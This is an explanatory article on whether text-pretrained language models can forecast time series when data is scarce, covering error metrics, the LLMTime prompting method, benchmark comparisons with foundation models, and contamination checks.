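# Pretraining on text as a substitute for time-series data: transfer from natural language to forecasting

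## What is forecasting with little data, and why might text help?

Time-series forecasting means predicting a quantity's future values from its past ones. Electricity companies forecast tomorrow's demand, and health agencies forecast how many people will have flu next month. Most methods learn from the quantity's recorded history and do badly when there is little of it. In the early 2020s, researchers began trying to solve this problem by applying language models, which are neural networks already trained on huge amounts of text, to numerical data. They still dispute whether this helps and how much numerical data it saves. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (Roger, Legate and colleagues, 2026) called the evidence contradictory.

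### Series, windows and forecasts

A time series is a sequence of numbers measured at successive times, such as hourly electricity demand. Many datasets hold several series side by side, such as the temperature and air pressure at one weather station. A forecasting model receives a stretch of past values, called the look-back window, and predicts the values for a number of future steps, called the horizon. With hourly data, a model might use the last 336 hours (two weeks) to forecast the next 96 (four days).

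A model can predict the whole forecast horizon at once, or it can predict one step, add that prediction to its input and repeat. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022) explain in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* that step-by-step forecasts vary less, but their errors accumulate because each mistake becomes part of the input for the next step. Language models write text one piece at a time, so a language model used directly as a forecaster has this weakness.

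A point forecast gives one number for each future step. A probabilistic forecast gives a spread of outcomes, either as a distribution or as a few quantiles (the outcome should fall below the 0.9 quantile nine times in ten). A hospital planning beds for a bad flu week needs the upper end of the spread more than the middle.

### How forecasters measure error

Suppose a small clinic counts 20, 24, 22, 26, 28 and 30 patients in six successive weeks. A model receives the first four counts and forecasts 27 for each of the last two weeks, missing by 1 and 3.

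The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the misses, here 2 patients. The mean squared error (MSE) averages their squares, (1 + 9) / 2 = 5. Squaring gives large misses more weight. A rival forecast of 26 and 28 would miss by 2 each time, so it would have the same MAE but a lower MSE of 4. The mean of the possible outcomes minimises expected MSE, and the median minimises expected MAE.

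An MAE of 2 patients can't be compared directly with an MAE of 300 megawatts. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2005) proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) as the standard for comparisons across series. It divides the MAE by the average error that a naive rule would have made on the known history. For a series without seasons, the naive rule repeats the last value. On the clinic's four known weeks, it would have missed by 4, 2 and 4, an average of 3.33, so the model's MASE is 2 / 3.33 = 0.6. A score below 1 means that the model's errors were smaller on average than the naive rule's errors on the known history. The naive rule itself can score above or below 1 on future weeks. Here it would forecast 26 for both weeks, miss by 2 and 4, and score 0.9.

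For seasonal series the yardstick changes to the value one season earlier. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, write the divisor as

a = (1 / (T − m)) · Σ |y_t − y_(t−m)|, summed from t = m + 1 to T,

where T is the length of the history and m the seasonal period, 12 for monthly data. Short histories cause trouble even here. The clinic's divisor rests on three differences, and with a yearly season and less than a year of data there is no divisor at all.

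The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) grades a whole distribution:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz.

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z, and 1[z ≥ y] is a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the actual value y. The score measures the gap between the forecast distribution and a perfect one. In the clinic's fifth week, 28 patients came. If a forecast gave equal chances to 27 and 29, F would differ from the step by 0.5 between those two values, so the score would be 0.5² × 2 = 0.5. A forecast with equal chances of 20 and 36 has the same centre but scores 4. A forecast with all its probability on 27 scores 1, which is its absolute error, so CRPS puts point and probabilistic forecasts on one scale.

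Benchmarks often use a handful of quantiles instead of the integral. The quantile loss for level q is 2 · max{q(y − ŷ), (1 − q)(ŷ − y)}, and its average over many levels approximates the CRPS. If a model predicts 30 as its 0.9 quantile, the loss is 0.4 for an outcome of 28 and 3.6 for an outcome of 32. Lower is better for all these measures.

### Three kinds of scarcity

The textbook section *Forecasting very short time series* says that the number of observations needed depends on how many parameters a model must estimate and how noisy the data are, and that the popular minimum of 30 has no justification. Some models do have a minimum. *Know your time series*, a chapter of a demand-forecasting textbook, says that a seasonal version of exponential smoothing, a classical method that weights recent values most heavily, needs at least 17 months of monthly data or nine quarters of quarterly data,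 and more if the series is noisy.

The standard example of a short time series in this literature is the Illness dataset, weekly US records of patients with influenza-like illness, which has 966 time steps and seven variables. It covers about eighteen and a half years, but flu comes in yearly waves, so it contains only about eighteen of them. Two years of hourly electricity data, by comparison, contain more than 700 daily cycles. With a look-back window of 104 weeks and a horizon of 60, each training example uses 164 consecutive weeks, so the Illness record yields 803 overlapping examples but only five that do not overlap. Even the one-layer linear forecaster that Zeng and colleagues proposed, which computes each future value as a weighted sum of the past ones, would need 104 × 60 = 6,240 weights, nearly as many as the 6,762 numbers in the entire dataset.

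**Few related series.** A short history matters less when a model can learn from many similar series. The Traffic dataset has 862 variables, one for each road sensor, and each sensor gives the model more examples of rush hour. The Illness dataset has seven columns, all about the same epidemic in the same country, so each adds little information beyond the others. A firm with one factory has a similar problem, no matter how long it has kept records.

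Sometimes nobody outside an institution can see comparable data, as is often the case with medical records. *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024), a large forecasting benchmark, has about 158 million observations in its test collection. Only 129,408 of them, less than 0.1%, come from healthcare, while 74 million come from energy. On healthcare, an automatically fitted ARIMA model (a classical statistical method with few parameters) had a CRPS of 0.63 relative to a seasonal naive forecast, where lower is better. The main comparison included six neural networks that had to learn each dataset from scratch, and the best of them reached 0.68. On energy, three of the six beat ARIMA, the best with 0.65 against 0.86. This is only suggestive, because the fields differ in more than size, but it is what one would expect if large networks need more data than is available in healthcare.

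A forecaster can make up for a series' short history by using related series. If the field has no shared data, the forecaster has to use data from outside the field, and text is one candidate.

### Language models and pretraining

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Given "the cat sat on the", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens, p(u₁) · p(u₂ | u₁) · p(u₃ | u₁, u₂) and so on. Training adjusts the network's weights (its numerical parameters) at each position in a large body of text, so that the token that came next becomes more probable. No one has to label the text, because it already contains the next token. Nearly all current language models are transformers, an architecture whose attention layers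 let each position use information from the positions before it.

Pretraining is general training done before anyone has a particular task in mind. Fine-tuning is further training on data from the new task. It may change all the weights, or only a few while the rest stay frozen. The alternative to pretraining is random initialisation, in which training starts from random weights.

Zero-shot forecasting means the model did not train on the target dataset, but it may have trained on other time series. This difference matters when judging how much data text can save. *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) wrote past values as digits and had language models such as GPT-3 continue the string, with no training on any series. In the zero-shot tests in *One Fits All* (Zhou, Niu and colleagues, 2023), the model first trained on one time-series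 dataset and then forecast another, so it needed no training data from the target but still needed other time-series data.

Few-shot forecasting means training on a small part of the target dataset. Zhou and colleagues used 5% or 10% of the training steps, and others followed. This simulates scarce data, but a tenth of the training data in Electricity, a benchmark with 321 hourly series, still contains far more numbers than the whole Illness dataset. Cutting the time steps shortens the history but keeps all 321 related series.

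### The argument from text to forecasting

The case for pretraining on text starts from the limits of time-series data. Gruver and colleagues pointed out that collections of series come from very different sources, sometimes with missing values, and lack the consistent scales and sampling rates of video or audio. A series in degrees every ten minutes and another in dollars every quarter do not obviously belong in the same training set. There was also no agreed training objective for such a mixture. Zhou and colleagues noted that the largest time-series datasets were less than 10 gigabytes, far smaller than the datasets used to train language models.

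Text does not have this problem, because it has already been pooled at enormous scale and next-token prediction works on all of it. Predicting the next token from earlier ones is also the same kind of task as forecasting. A good predictor of text has to recognize repetition and continue patterns, and many series consist largely of repetition and trend. If those abilities are general enough, a model could apply them to a new series without first training on a collection of series from that field.

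Pretraining on text could greatly reduce the data a forecasting task needs, because models with more parameters to train generally need more data. A network with hundreds of millions of weights cannot learn them from 966 weeks of flu data. If the weights are already trained and only a small part must adapt, the flu data are needed only to adjust that part. Gruver and colleagues went further and suggested that zero-shot forecasting could perform well "without requiring significant computational resources, domain expertise, or many downstream training data points", where "downstream" refers to the task at hand. They also suggested that fewer time series would need to be gathered for pretraining, with text "substituting" for them.

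The weak point in the argument for transfer is the inference that useful patterns carry over because text and time series are both sequences. Words are discrete symbols with meanings, while measurements are continuous quantities. *Large Language Models for Time Series*, a survey by Zhang, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), treats this gap as the central difficulty. Before work on text-trained forecasters took off, Zeng and colleagues had raised a deeper doubt about transformers in general. They argued that attention is good at relating meaningful elements to each other, but that a single electricity reading has hardly any meaning on its own and the order of the readings is what matters. Attention by itself ignores order, so transformers need added position information to recover it.

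Time-series data is also less scarce than it was. By 2024 Aksu and colleagues had assembled 4.5 million series with 230 billion data points for pretraining. Models pretrained on such collections can now forecast unseen series without task-specific training, as *From Big Time Series Forecasting to Foundation Models for Structured Data* (Zhang, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) describes. The argument for text is therefore strongest today in areas where these collections contain little data.

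### Two claims and a rival explanation

The strong claim about pretraining on text is that it can replace time-series data, so that a model trained only on text forecasts about as well as one trained on time series. The weak claim is that it reduces the amount of time-series data needed to reach a given accuracy. The weak claim can be true even if the strong one is false, and a good zero-shot result on a few datasets does not show how much data text would save on others.

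Researchers test the strong claim by comparing a text-trained model that has had no time-series training with forecasters trained on plenty of time-series data. They test the weak claim by training a text-pretrained network and an identical network with random weights on the same time-series data. *Small Vocabularies, Big Gains (2025)* reports that text-pretrained weights gave errors lower than or comparable to those from random weights. Effective data transfer measures how much more time-series data the randomly initialised model needs to match the pretrained one. Roger and colleagues measure it in training steps.

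The rival explanation is that good forecasts come from the architecture rather than from pretraining on text. A forecaster built on a language model also has parts that rescale the input, group neighbouring values into patches and learn an output layer from the target data. These might produce good forecasts whatever text the language model was trained on. Roger and colleagues note that some earlier studies found little benefit from language pretraining and credited the architecture or the way numbers become tokens, while others found strong gains with little data, in new fields or under distribution shift (a change in how the data behave between training and use). Deciding between the two explanations requires a comparison that changes the pretraining and holds everything else fixed. Beating an older forecasting model is not enough, because the older model differs in its architecture as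 well as its training.

Zhou and colleagues ran an early version of that comparison on 10% of the training data, using GPT-2, a 2019 language model. On ETTh1, a dataset of hourly readings from an electricity transformer, they report an MSE of 0.427 with pretrained weights and 1.326 with random ones. But the paper gives the same 0.427 for the pretrained model with the full training data, and the scores on the other two datasets in the comparison also match their full-data counterparts. In the paper's main few-shot results, the pretrained model scores 0.590 on ETTh1. The fairer comparison is therefore 0.590 against 1.326, still a wide gap. On the related dataset ETTh2, the gap is smaller, at 0.397 against 0.502. The few-shot results leave out Illness, the only truly small dataset in the suite. With all of Illness to train on, the GPT-2 model had an MSE of 1.925, worse than the 1.443 of PatchTST,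 a transformer with no text pretraining.

### What the benchmarks contain

Much of the evidence comes from two families of benchmarks. The older one is a small suite of public datasets that Zeng and colleagues and many others used for long-horizon forecasting. Four of these datasets make up ETT (electricity transformer temperature), which covers two transformers, each recorded hourly (ETTh1 and ETTh2) and every 15 minutes (ETTm1 and ETTm2).

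| Dataset | Variables | Time steps | Interval | Total values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, ETTh2 (each) | 7 | 17,420 | 1 hour | 121,940 |
| ETTm1, ETTm2 (each) | 7 | 69,680 | 15 minutes | 487,760 |
| Weather | 21 | 52,696 | 10 minutes | 1,106,616 |
| Electricity | 321 | 26,304 | 1 hour | 8,443,584 |
| Traffic | 862 | 17,544 | 1 hour | 15,122,928 |
| Illness | 7 | 966 | 1 week | 6,762 |

The usual horizons are 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps, or 24 to 60 weeks for Illness. Researchers standardise each variable and score point forecasts by MSE and MAE, so always forecasting the long-run average would give an MSE of roughly 1. Zeng and colleagues showed that one-layer linear forecasters beat the best transformer of the time on this suite, usually by 20% to 50%. On a further dataset of daily exchange rates, repeating the last value beat every transformer they tested. A win by a text-trained model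 on the suite therefore means little unless the comparison included simple baselines.

GIFT-Eval is much broader, with 23 test datasets containing 144,000 series and 177 million data points. They cover seven fields and ten sampling frequencies, from every ten seconds to once a year. Combining the datasets and frequencies with horizons of 6 to 900 steps gives 97 test configurations. Aksu and colleagues keep the last 10% of each dataset for testing and divide each model's CRPS by that of the seasonal naive forecast, so 1.0 means no improvement on repeating the last season. They also rank the models on every configuration and average the ranks, which keeps one unusual dataset from dominating.

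Both families use public data, so a language model's training text may include the benchmark files themselves. Gruver and colleagues acknowledged this risk and added tests on data that could not have been in the training text. Shchur and colleagues see no practical way to detect such leakage automatically and rely on developers to declare which datasets their models trained on, but developers who don't disclose a language model's training corpus make no such declaration.

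## Can a model trained on text forecast from a prompt alone?

The strictest test of the strong claim uses no time-series training. A researcher writes a series' past values into a prompt and reads the language model's continuation as a forecast. In 2023, Gruver and colleagues' version of this method, LLMTime, matched or beat models trained on the target series. Later tests against stronger forecasting methods reversed that result on most real data. As of mid-2026, time-series foundation models, networks pretrained on many time series, still beat frontier language models when both get only past values.

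### How LLMTime turns a series into text

Most of LLMTime's method concerns how to write numbers as text, because tokenisers split them in awkward places. GPT-3's tokeniser splits 42235630 into 422, 35 and 630, and changing a single digit can produce entirely different pieces. The clinic's patient counts from the previous section (20, 24, 22 and 26 over four weeks) illustrate how the method avoids this.

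LLMTime first rescales each value z:

x = (z − b) / a, with b = min − β · (max − min),

where a is the α-percentile of the shifted values z − b, and α and β are adjustable settings. With β = 0.5, b is 20 − 0.5 × 6 = 17, so the shifted values are 3, 7, 5 and 9. With α = 0.5, a is their median, 6. The rescaled series is 0.50, 1.17, 0.83 and 1.50. Dividing by a percentile instead of the maximum leaves some values above 1, so the prompt contains numbers of different lengths, and the model can go on to write values larger than any in the history.

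LLMTime then keeps a fixed number of decimals and drops the decimal point, which carries no information once the precision is fixed. With two decimals, the clinic's series becomes 50, 116, 83 and 150 (the method cuts off extra decimals). For GPT-3 it puts spaces between the digits and commas between the weeks:

"5 0 , 1 1 6 , 8 3 , 1 5 0"

With spaces between the digits, each digit is one token. LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, already tokenizes digits separately, and the added spaces made its forecasts worse.

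The language model continues this string one token at a time. If it writes "1 8 3 , 2 1 6", undoing the rescaling gives 1.83 × 6 + 17 = 27.98 and 2.16 × 6 + 17 = 29.96, or about 28 and 30 patients. LLMTime samples around 20 continuations. Their median at each step is the point forecast, and their quantiles give a probabilistic forecast.

On some datasets, Gruver and colleagues chose α, β and the precision separately for each series. They held back the last part of the known history and picked the settings under which the model gave that part the highest probability. This fits the method slightly to each series without changing the model's weights.

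### From digits to a probability density

Samples show where the forecasts fall. To score a model by how probable it made the actual outcome, LLMTime also needs a continuous density. With n decimals in base B, every written number stands for a bin of width B⁻ⁿ, here 0.01. The probability p_k of bin k is the product of the probabilities of its digits. LLMTime spreads it evenly across the bin:

p(x) = Σ_k p_k · U_k(x), where U_k(x) = Bⁿ if k·B⁻ⁿ ≤ x < (k + 1)·B⁻ⁿ, and 0 otherwise.

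For a value in bin k, this gives log p(x) = log p_k + n log B. Converting back to the original units adds log |dx/dz|.

Suppose the model gives "1" a probability of 0.5, then "8" 0.2, then "3" 0.2, and a comma is almost certain to follow. The bin for 1.83 has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02. The bin is 0.01 wide, so the density there is 0.02 / 0.01 = 2. One rescaled unit is 6 patients, so the density at 28 patients is 2 / 6 = 0.33 per patient.

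A model that predicts numbers digit by digit can represent distributions that a bell curve cannot, such as those with several peaks or long tails. Gruver and colleagues trained a small digit-by-digit network on only 200 samples from each of several awkward distributions, and it matched or beat standard density estimation methods. The network had no text pretraining, so this advantage comes from writing numbers as digits.

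### How it compared with models trained on the series

The tests used GPT-3 and the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 on three collections. Darts has eight single series, such as monthly air passengers. From the Monash archive, the researchers took 19 datasets that were cheap enough to run, with horizons short enough to fit in the prompt. The third collection was five long-horizon datasets, including Electricity, Traffic and Weather, scored only on the final 96 or 192 steps of each series.

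The competing models, all trained on the target data, included ARIMA, neural forecasters such as N-BEATS and N-HiTS, the published Monash baselines and four transformers, among them Autoformer and FEDformer. LLMTime came first or second by MAE on each collection. On Darts, it also beat every competing model on CRPS and likelihood in aggregate. The result most relevant to scarce data comes from a test on Darts in which the researchers gave the models only a fraction of the history. The trained models got worse quickly, while LLMTime still assigned high likelihood to the outcomes.

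The comparison favored LLMTime in two ways. A neural network trained on one short Darts series has little data to learn from. On the long-horizon data, the baselines were transformers and included no linear model, although Zeng and colleagues had already outperformed transformers of that kind with one-layer linear models.

How the numbers were written mattered a great deal. PromptCast, an earlier method, puts unscaled values into an English question about the next steps. LLMTime had clearly lower errors than PromptCast on Darts with the same two language models.

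### Why a text model can continue a series

Gruver and colleagues trace the results partly to language models' bias towards simple rules. They generated noisy data from x + cos(x) and fitted formulas of increasing complexity to the first 70% of it. GPT-3 gave the highest likelihood to continuations from formulas that balanced fit against complexity. This bias helps forecasting because very complex formulas tend to extrapolate badly.

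Language models also tend to repeat earlier patterns, which is a nuisance in prose but useful for seasonal data. After 4.2, 8.6, 1.0, 4.2, 8.6, a model that does this will write 1.0 without any knowledge of seasons. Continuing a trend takes a little arithmetic, such as adding 1.4 to extend 0.2, 1.6, 3.0, 4.4. Series that combine a trend with a seasonal pattern are harder, because the model has to identify both and calculate both within a few tokens. GPT-3 managed such combinations only sometimes, and GPT-4 more consistently.

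This explanation fits clean, rule-like series best. The researchers also found that GPT-3 and LLaMA models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, made better forecasts. That is consistent with transfer from text, but the better models were also bigger, so the improvement could come from their size instead of the training text.

GPT-4 broke the pattern and forecast worse than GPT-3, with a much higher CRPS on Darts. Its tokeniser did not split numbers into single digits even with added spaces, and OpenAI's interface did not return the probabilities needed to tune the settings. OpenAI had also trained GPT-4 on human feedback to act as an assistant, which is known to make a model's probabilities less reliable. Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3 cannot separate these possible causes, but LLaMA-2 comes in base and chat versions of the same size, which allows a cleaner comparison.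 The chat versions forecast much worse, which suggests assistant training is part of the problem.

### Better prompts, better baselines

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LSTPrompt*, tried to improve the instructions instead of the number format. Their prompt tells the model to split the horizon into short-term and long-term parts, look for recent changes in the first and periodic patterns in the second, and pause to reassess every few steps. On a set of stock series, this cut the normalised error by 46.7% compared with a standard prompt. It beat LLMTime in all 12 benchmark tests, and in six it also beat the best model trained on the data. *Tracing the Evidence Behind Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) groups LSTPrompt with LLMTime because both change only the interface and leave the pretrained weights unchanged.

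LSTPrompt's results on newer data are mixed. On stocks and weather, it beat every trained model at every horizon, but the stock comparison did not include a forecast that simply repeats the last price, and the trained models' errors were very large. On weekly flu data, the case closest to real data scarcity, it beat the best trained model at a horizon of four weeks (an error of 0.42 against 0.51) but lost at 12, 20 and 24 weeks.

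Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLMs as Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasters*, supplied the missing baseline by training linear models only on the values that the language model gets in its prompt. They cut one window of 384 steps into overlapping training examples, each with 96 steps of input and 96 of output, which gives 7 × (384 − 192 + 1) = 1,351 examples for ETTm2's seven variables. The linear models then forecast the same final window as GPT-4o, which used the LLMTime prompt.

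| MAE | ETTm2 | Exchange rates | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, LLMTime prompt | 0.232 | 0.360 | 0.188 |
| ARIMA | 0.340 | 0.346 | 0.310 |
| N-BEATS | 0.280 | 0.381 | 0.217 |
| DLinear-S (linear, one window) | 0.204 | 0.230 | 0.164 |
| RLinear-S (linear, one window) | 0.182 | 0.257 | 0.139 |

GPT-4o beat N-BEATS on all three datasets and ARIMA on two, much as LLMTime had done in 2023, but it lost to both linear models on all three. On these datasets, text pretraining helped less than fitting a linear rule to the history already in the prompt. The linear models had the advantage of learning from examples pooled across all the variables, while the language model forecast each variable separately. With only a single series, the linear models would have far fewer examples to learn from.

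Park and colleagues also tried three other prompts with GPT-4o, including one that asks for step-by-step reasoning and one that adds worked examples. With 384 past values, none had a lower MAE than plain LLMTime on ETTm2 or Weather. With 768, all three beat LLMTime on ETTm2, but their MAEs were still higher than the 0.232 that LLMTime had reached with 384. Park and colleagues did not test LSTPrompt itself.

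### Small noise, large errors

Park and colleagues attribute much of the early success to unusually clean series. GPT-4's forecasts were close to perfect on exact mathematical functions, but adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to values between 0 and 1 sharply raised its errors.

The pattern was similar on eight real series. Without added noise, GPT-4 had an MAE of 0.70, slightly better than the linear models' 0.71 and 0.72. Random noise raised GPT-4's error to 0.73 and LLaMA-3 8B's from 0.72 to 1.03. When the researchers replaced some values with a constant to imitate missing readings, GPT-4's error reached 0.91. The linear models' errors barely changed in most of these tests.

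Writing numbers as digits probably contributes. The values 0.299 and 0.301 are almost equal, but truncated to two decimals they become "2 9" and "3 0", which have no digit in common. A fitted linear model averages over many past values, so small errors largely cancel. Park and colleagues also suspect the token encoding, but they did not isolate the mechanism. Smoothing the input with a Gaussian filter lowered GPT-4o's MAE on ETTm2 from 0.232 to 0.200, between the scores of the two linear models, but raised LLaMA-3.1 70B's from 0.246 to 0.266.

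*Enhancing Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting in Off-the-Shelf LLMs via Noise Injection* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that deliberately adding noise helps. The method makes many copies of the history, adds fresh random noise to each, and takes the median of the resulting forecasts, so a mistake caused by one particular string of digits tends to drop out. This finding and that of Park and colleagues can both hold, because in Park's tests the noise had already damaged the only history available. The theoretical argument for noise injection is weaker than the experiments, because its main inequality compares signed differences between forecast and target, and a smaller signed difference can be a larger error.

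### Reasoning models and small models

Models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer might handle trends and seasons better. Wang, Cheng and Liu (2025), in *Can Slow-thinking LLMs Reason Over Time?*, tested DeepSeek-R1, one such model, on ten datasets without training it on them. Its MSE was lower than LLMTime's on all ten and lower than every trained model's on five: ETTh1, ETTh2, wind power and air quality at two stations. It did clearly worse on others, including a medical series where its MSE was 79.5 and PatchTST's was 50.7.

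These wins are less impressive than they look. The prompts contained timestamps and descriptions of the data as well as the numbers, so the test was not purely numerical. Each model had only 96 past values on most datasets, and the comparison left out time-series foundation models and seasonal naive forecasts.

A very small language model forecast badly from a prompt alone. Roger and colleagues, whose main experiments train a language model on time series, also tested Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, on series written as text. Over 64 steps its MSE was 213 million, against 345,041 for ARIMA and about 251,000 for Chronos-Bolt, a time-series foundation model. Its MASE was 9,911, against 6.6 and 6.1. Its CRPS was only four to five times as high as theirs, at 489 against 117 and 102. The gap between the measures suggests that a minority of extremely large outputs dominates the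 squared errors. Roger and colleagues conclude that language models need training on time series to be useful forecasters, but a test of one very small model cannot show that this is true of large ones.

Somewhat larger open models also fail when prompted directly. *LLM as Forecasting Planner* (2026) tested four models with three to eight billion parameters on standardised daily environmental data. Their mean squared errors ranged from 1.0 to 8.1, where always predicting the average would score about 1. Two time-series foundation models scored 0.42 and 0.48. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the errors of two of the four language models above 1,000. NEXUS, another method that used the same language models as forecasters, reached about 0.34, so these models can do better than they do with direct prompting.

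### Where frontier models stand

*GIFT-Eval-CTX* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test. They drew 10,000 forecasting windows from 20 GIFT-Eval datasets, with horizons of 30 to 900 steps, and gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 only the past values. They measured accuracy as MASE relative to a seasonal naive forecast.

| Model, history only | Short | Medium | Long | Overall |
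|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.750 | 0.795 | 0.823 | 0.780 |
| Moirai-2 | 0.740 | 0.798 | 0.852 | 0.782 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.764 | 0.803 | 0.848 | 0.795 |
| Toto-2 | 0.765 | 0.811 | 0.851 | 0.798 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.851 | 1.071 | 1.049 | 0.953 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.967 | 1.325 | 1.206 | 1.109 |

Overall, GPT-5.6 Sol was about 5% better than repeating the last season, and Claude Opus 4.8 was 11% worse. All four foundation models were at least 20% better. The researchers kept only windows on which leading foundation models had all made sizeable errors, so the foundation models' lead could well be wider on ordinary windows.

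Part of the loss at longer horizons comes from writing the wrong number of values. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the requested number in only 38.9% of medium-horizon forecasts, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 2.3%. Liu, Yan and colleagues cut off extra values and padded forecasts that were too short. At short horizons the lengths were almost always right, but the language models still trailed every foundation model. Both language models improved greatly when given a description of what would happen in the forecast window, but that tests the use of context rather than forecasting from numbers alone.

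Language models did better than time-series foundation models on a different kind of numerical task. *WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) contains 37,665 tasks built from simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks. Each task gives the model the past and future values of covariates, which are other variables that influence the target. The history shows how the target responded to earlier changes in the covariates, and the model has to forecast its response to another change. Claude Opus 4.8 reduced error by 72.5% relative to a forecast that repeats the last value, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reduced it by 70.0%, compared with 64.5% for the best time-series foundation model, t0-gamma.

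The lead disappeared on the hardest tasks. When an event pushed the covariates beyond their historical range, Claude Opus 4.8's improvement fell from 84.8% to 50.3%. When five covariates moved beyond that range at once, its improvement was 19%, and t0-gamma had the best score at 27%.

The outcomes probably differ because a model can do well on the simulated tasks by finding a rule. Ashok and colleagues imposed exact relationships between covariates and target, so a model that works out the relationship can apply it. More reasoning helped, raising Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 58.2% at medium effort to 70.0% at high effort. Most GIFT-Eval-CTX windows come from noisy real measurements, and their histories contain no such events to learn from. Park and colleagues likewise found that language models do best on clean, rule-governed series.

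The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) describes forecasts from prompts alone as fragile and often less accurate than statistical baselines. *TFRBench* (2026) reports that general language models can match or beat time-series foundation models, but only with structured reasoning and external knowledge.

### Context length and cost

Digits use up much of a model's context window, the maximum text it can take in at once. If each value takes four tokens, one for each of three digits and one for a comma, LLaMA-2's 4,096 tokens hold about 1,000 values, or six weeks of hourly data, and the forecast must fit in the same space. On the Monash data, Gruver and colleagues cut the histories for GPT-3 to the latest 500 observations.

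Longer context windows have since allowed prompts to include more history, but this has not reliably improved forecasts. When Park and colleagues doubled GPT-4o's input on ETTm2 from 384 to 768 values while keeping the LLMTime prompt, its MAE rose from 0.232 to 0.330. Wang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's errors fell and then rose as the look-back window grew.

Forecasting from a prompt takes more computation as the number of series grows. LLMTime forecasts each variable separately, so a single forecast for all 862 sensors in the Traffic dataset takes 17,240 continuations at 20 samples each. Gruver and colleagues left GPT-3 out of their long-horizon tests because of the price of calling it. On WhatIf-Bench, Claude Opus 4.8 took 270 seconds per series, while t0-gamma took 0.043. That delay hardly matters to a firm with one important series, but it rules the method out for a retailer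 with a million products. Park and colleagues even trained linear models and forecast with them in less time than a LLaMA-2 model with seven billion parameters took to write its forecast.

Forecasting a full distribution takes more computation. Ashok and colleagues found that requests for many quantiles exceeded the models' output length and caused formatting failures, so they asked only for the median. The hospital that needs the upper end of the flu forecast would have to sample the model repeatedly instead.

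### Has the model already read the answers?

The public series in these benchmarks may be in a language model's training text. *It's TIME* (2026) argues that such leaks are harder to spot in numbers than in prose, because a reader can't recognise a run of measurements by its meaning. Even training on a different period of the same series can leak information, since neighbouring periods resemble each other.

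To check that a model isn't recalling a series from its training text, researchers usually test it on data recorded after that text ends. Gruver and colleagues did this with three series from after GPT-3's cutoff in September 2021: traffic in Istanbul, the share price of the chipmaker TSMC, and electricity in Turkey. GPT-3 matched or beat the trained baselines on the last 30 observations of each. They also argued that their unusual spacing of digits was unlikely to appear in any training text. The results are encouraging, but they cover only 90 observations in total. Liu, Zhao and colleagues used test data from after June 2023 for the same reason, and Yin and colleagues built two new datasets from outside their models' training text. Simulated series, such as those in WhatIf-Bench, also avoid the problem because nobody published their values before the test.

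Researchers can also test directly for memorization. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) describes a method for public tables of data. It creates altered versions of a dataset, asks the model to fill in missing entries or identify the real version, and compares the answers with those of simple non-neural methods. Researchers then use a statistical test to check whether the model does suspiciously well. In finance, *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) examined scores that estimate whether a text was in a model's training data. It warns that publication before the cutoff does not prove that a sentence was in the training data.

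*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) cites evidence that telling a model to forget everything after a given date only partly suppresses its knowledge of later facts. The problem is serious for widely reported figures such as national economic indicators. The safest remedy is live evaluation, in which researchers collect the forecast before the outcome exists.

Memorisation can only raise a language model's score, so it casts more doubt on wins than on losses. DeepSeek-R1's wins came on public datasets, some nearly a decade old, and its prompts included the real dates, which could make recall easier. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 lost to all four foundation models on GIFT-Eval-CTX, which also draws on public data, even though any remembered values would have helped them.

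## How are text-trained models adapted to take in numbers?

In a prompt, every number has to be written in the language model's text vocabulary, which makes the input long and the forecasts fragile. From 2023, researchers also tried replacing the parts of the model that read and write text with new parts trained on time series, while keeping the layers in between, called the backbone. The new input part, the encoder, turns numbers into vectors that the backbone can process, and the new output part, the decoder, turns the backbone's results into a forecast. Training these parts still requires time-series data, so these methods are relevant to the weak claim, that text reduces the need for such data.

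### From 512 values to 16 tokens

Take 512 hourly readings of electricity demand, about three weeks, and a backbone made from GPT-2, which represents every token as a vector of 768 numbers. A typical adapted model forecasts the next 96 hours in five steps:

1. It normalises the window by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. If demand averaged 300 megawatts with a standard deviation of 50, a reading of 375 becomes 1.5.
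2. It cuts the 512 values into 16 patches of 32 consecutive values.
3. The encoder multiplies each patch by a table of 32 × 768 trained weights, the same table for every patch. Each patch becomes a vector of 768 numbers, the size of a GPT-2 word embedding (the vector that stands for a word inside the model).
4. The backbone processes the 16 vectors as it would a text of 16 tokens.
5. The decoder joins the 16 output vectors into one list of 12,288 numbers and computes each future value as a weighted sum of them. The model then reverses the normalisation, so an output of 0.4 becomes 320 megawatts.

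Normalisation lets the model learn from the shape of a series whatever its level, which helps when demand has grown since the training period. Patching partly answers Zeng and colleagues' doubt about single readings, because a patch of 32 can show a morning rise or a quiet night. Patches also shorten the input, since the same 512 values would take about 3,070 tokens if written as four-digit numbers in LLaMA's format.

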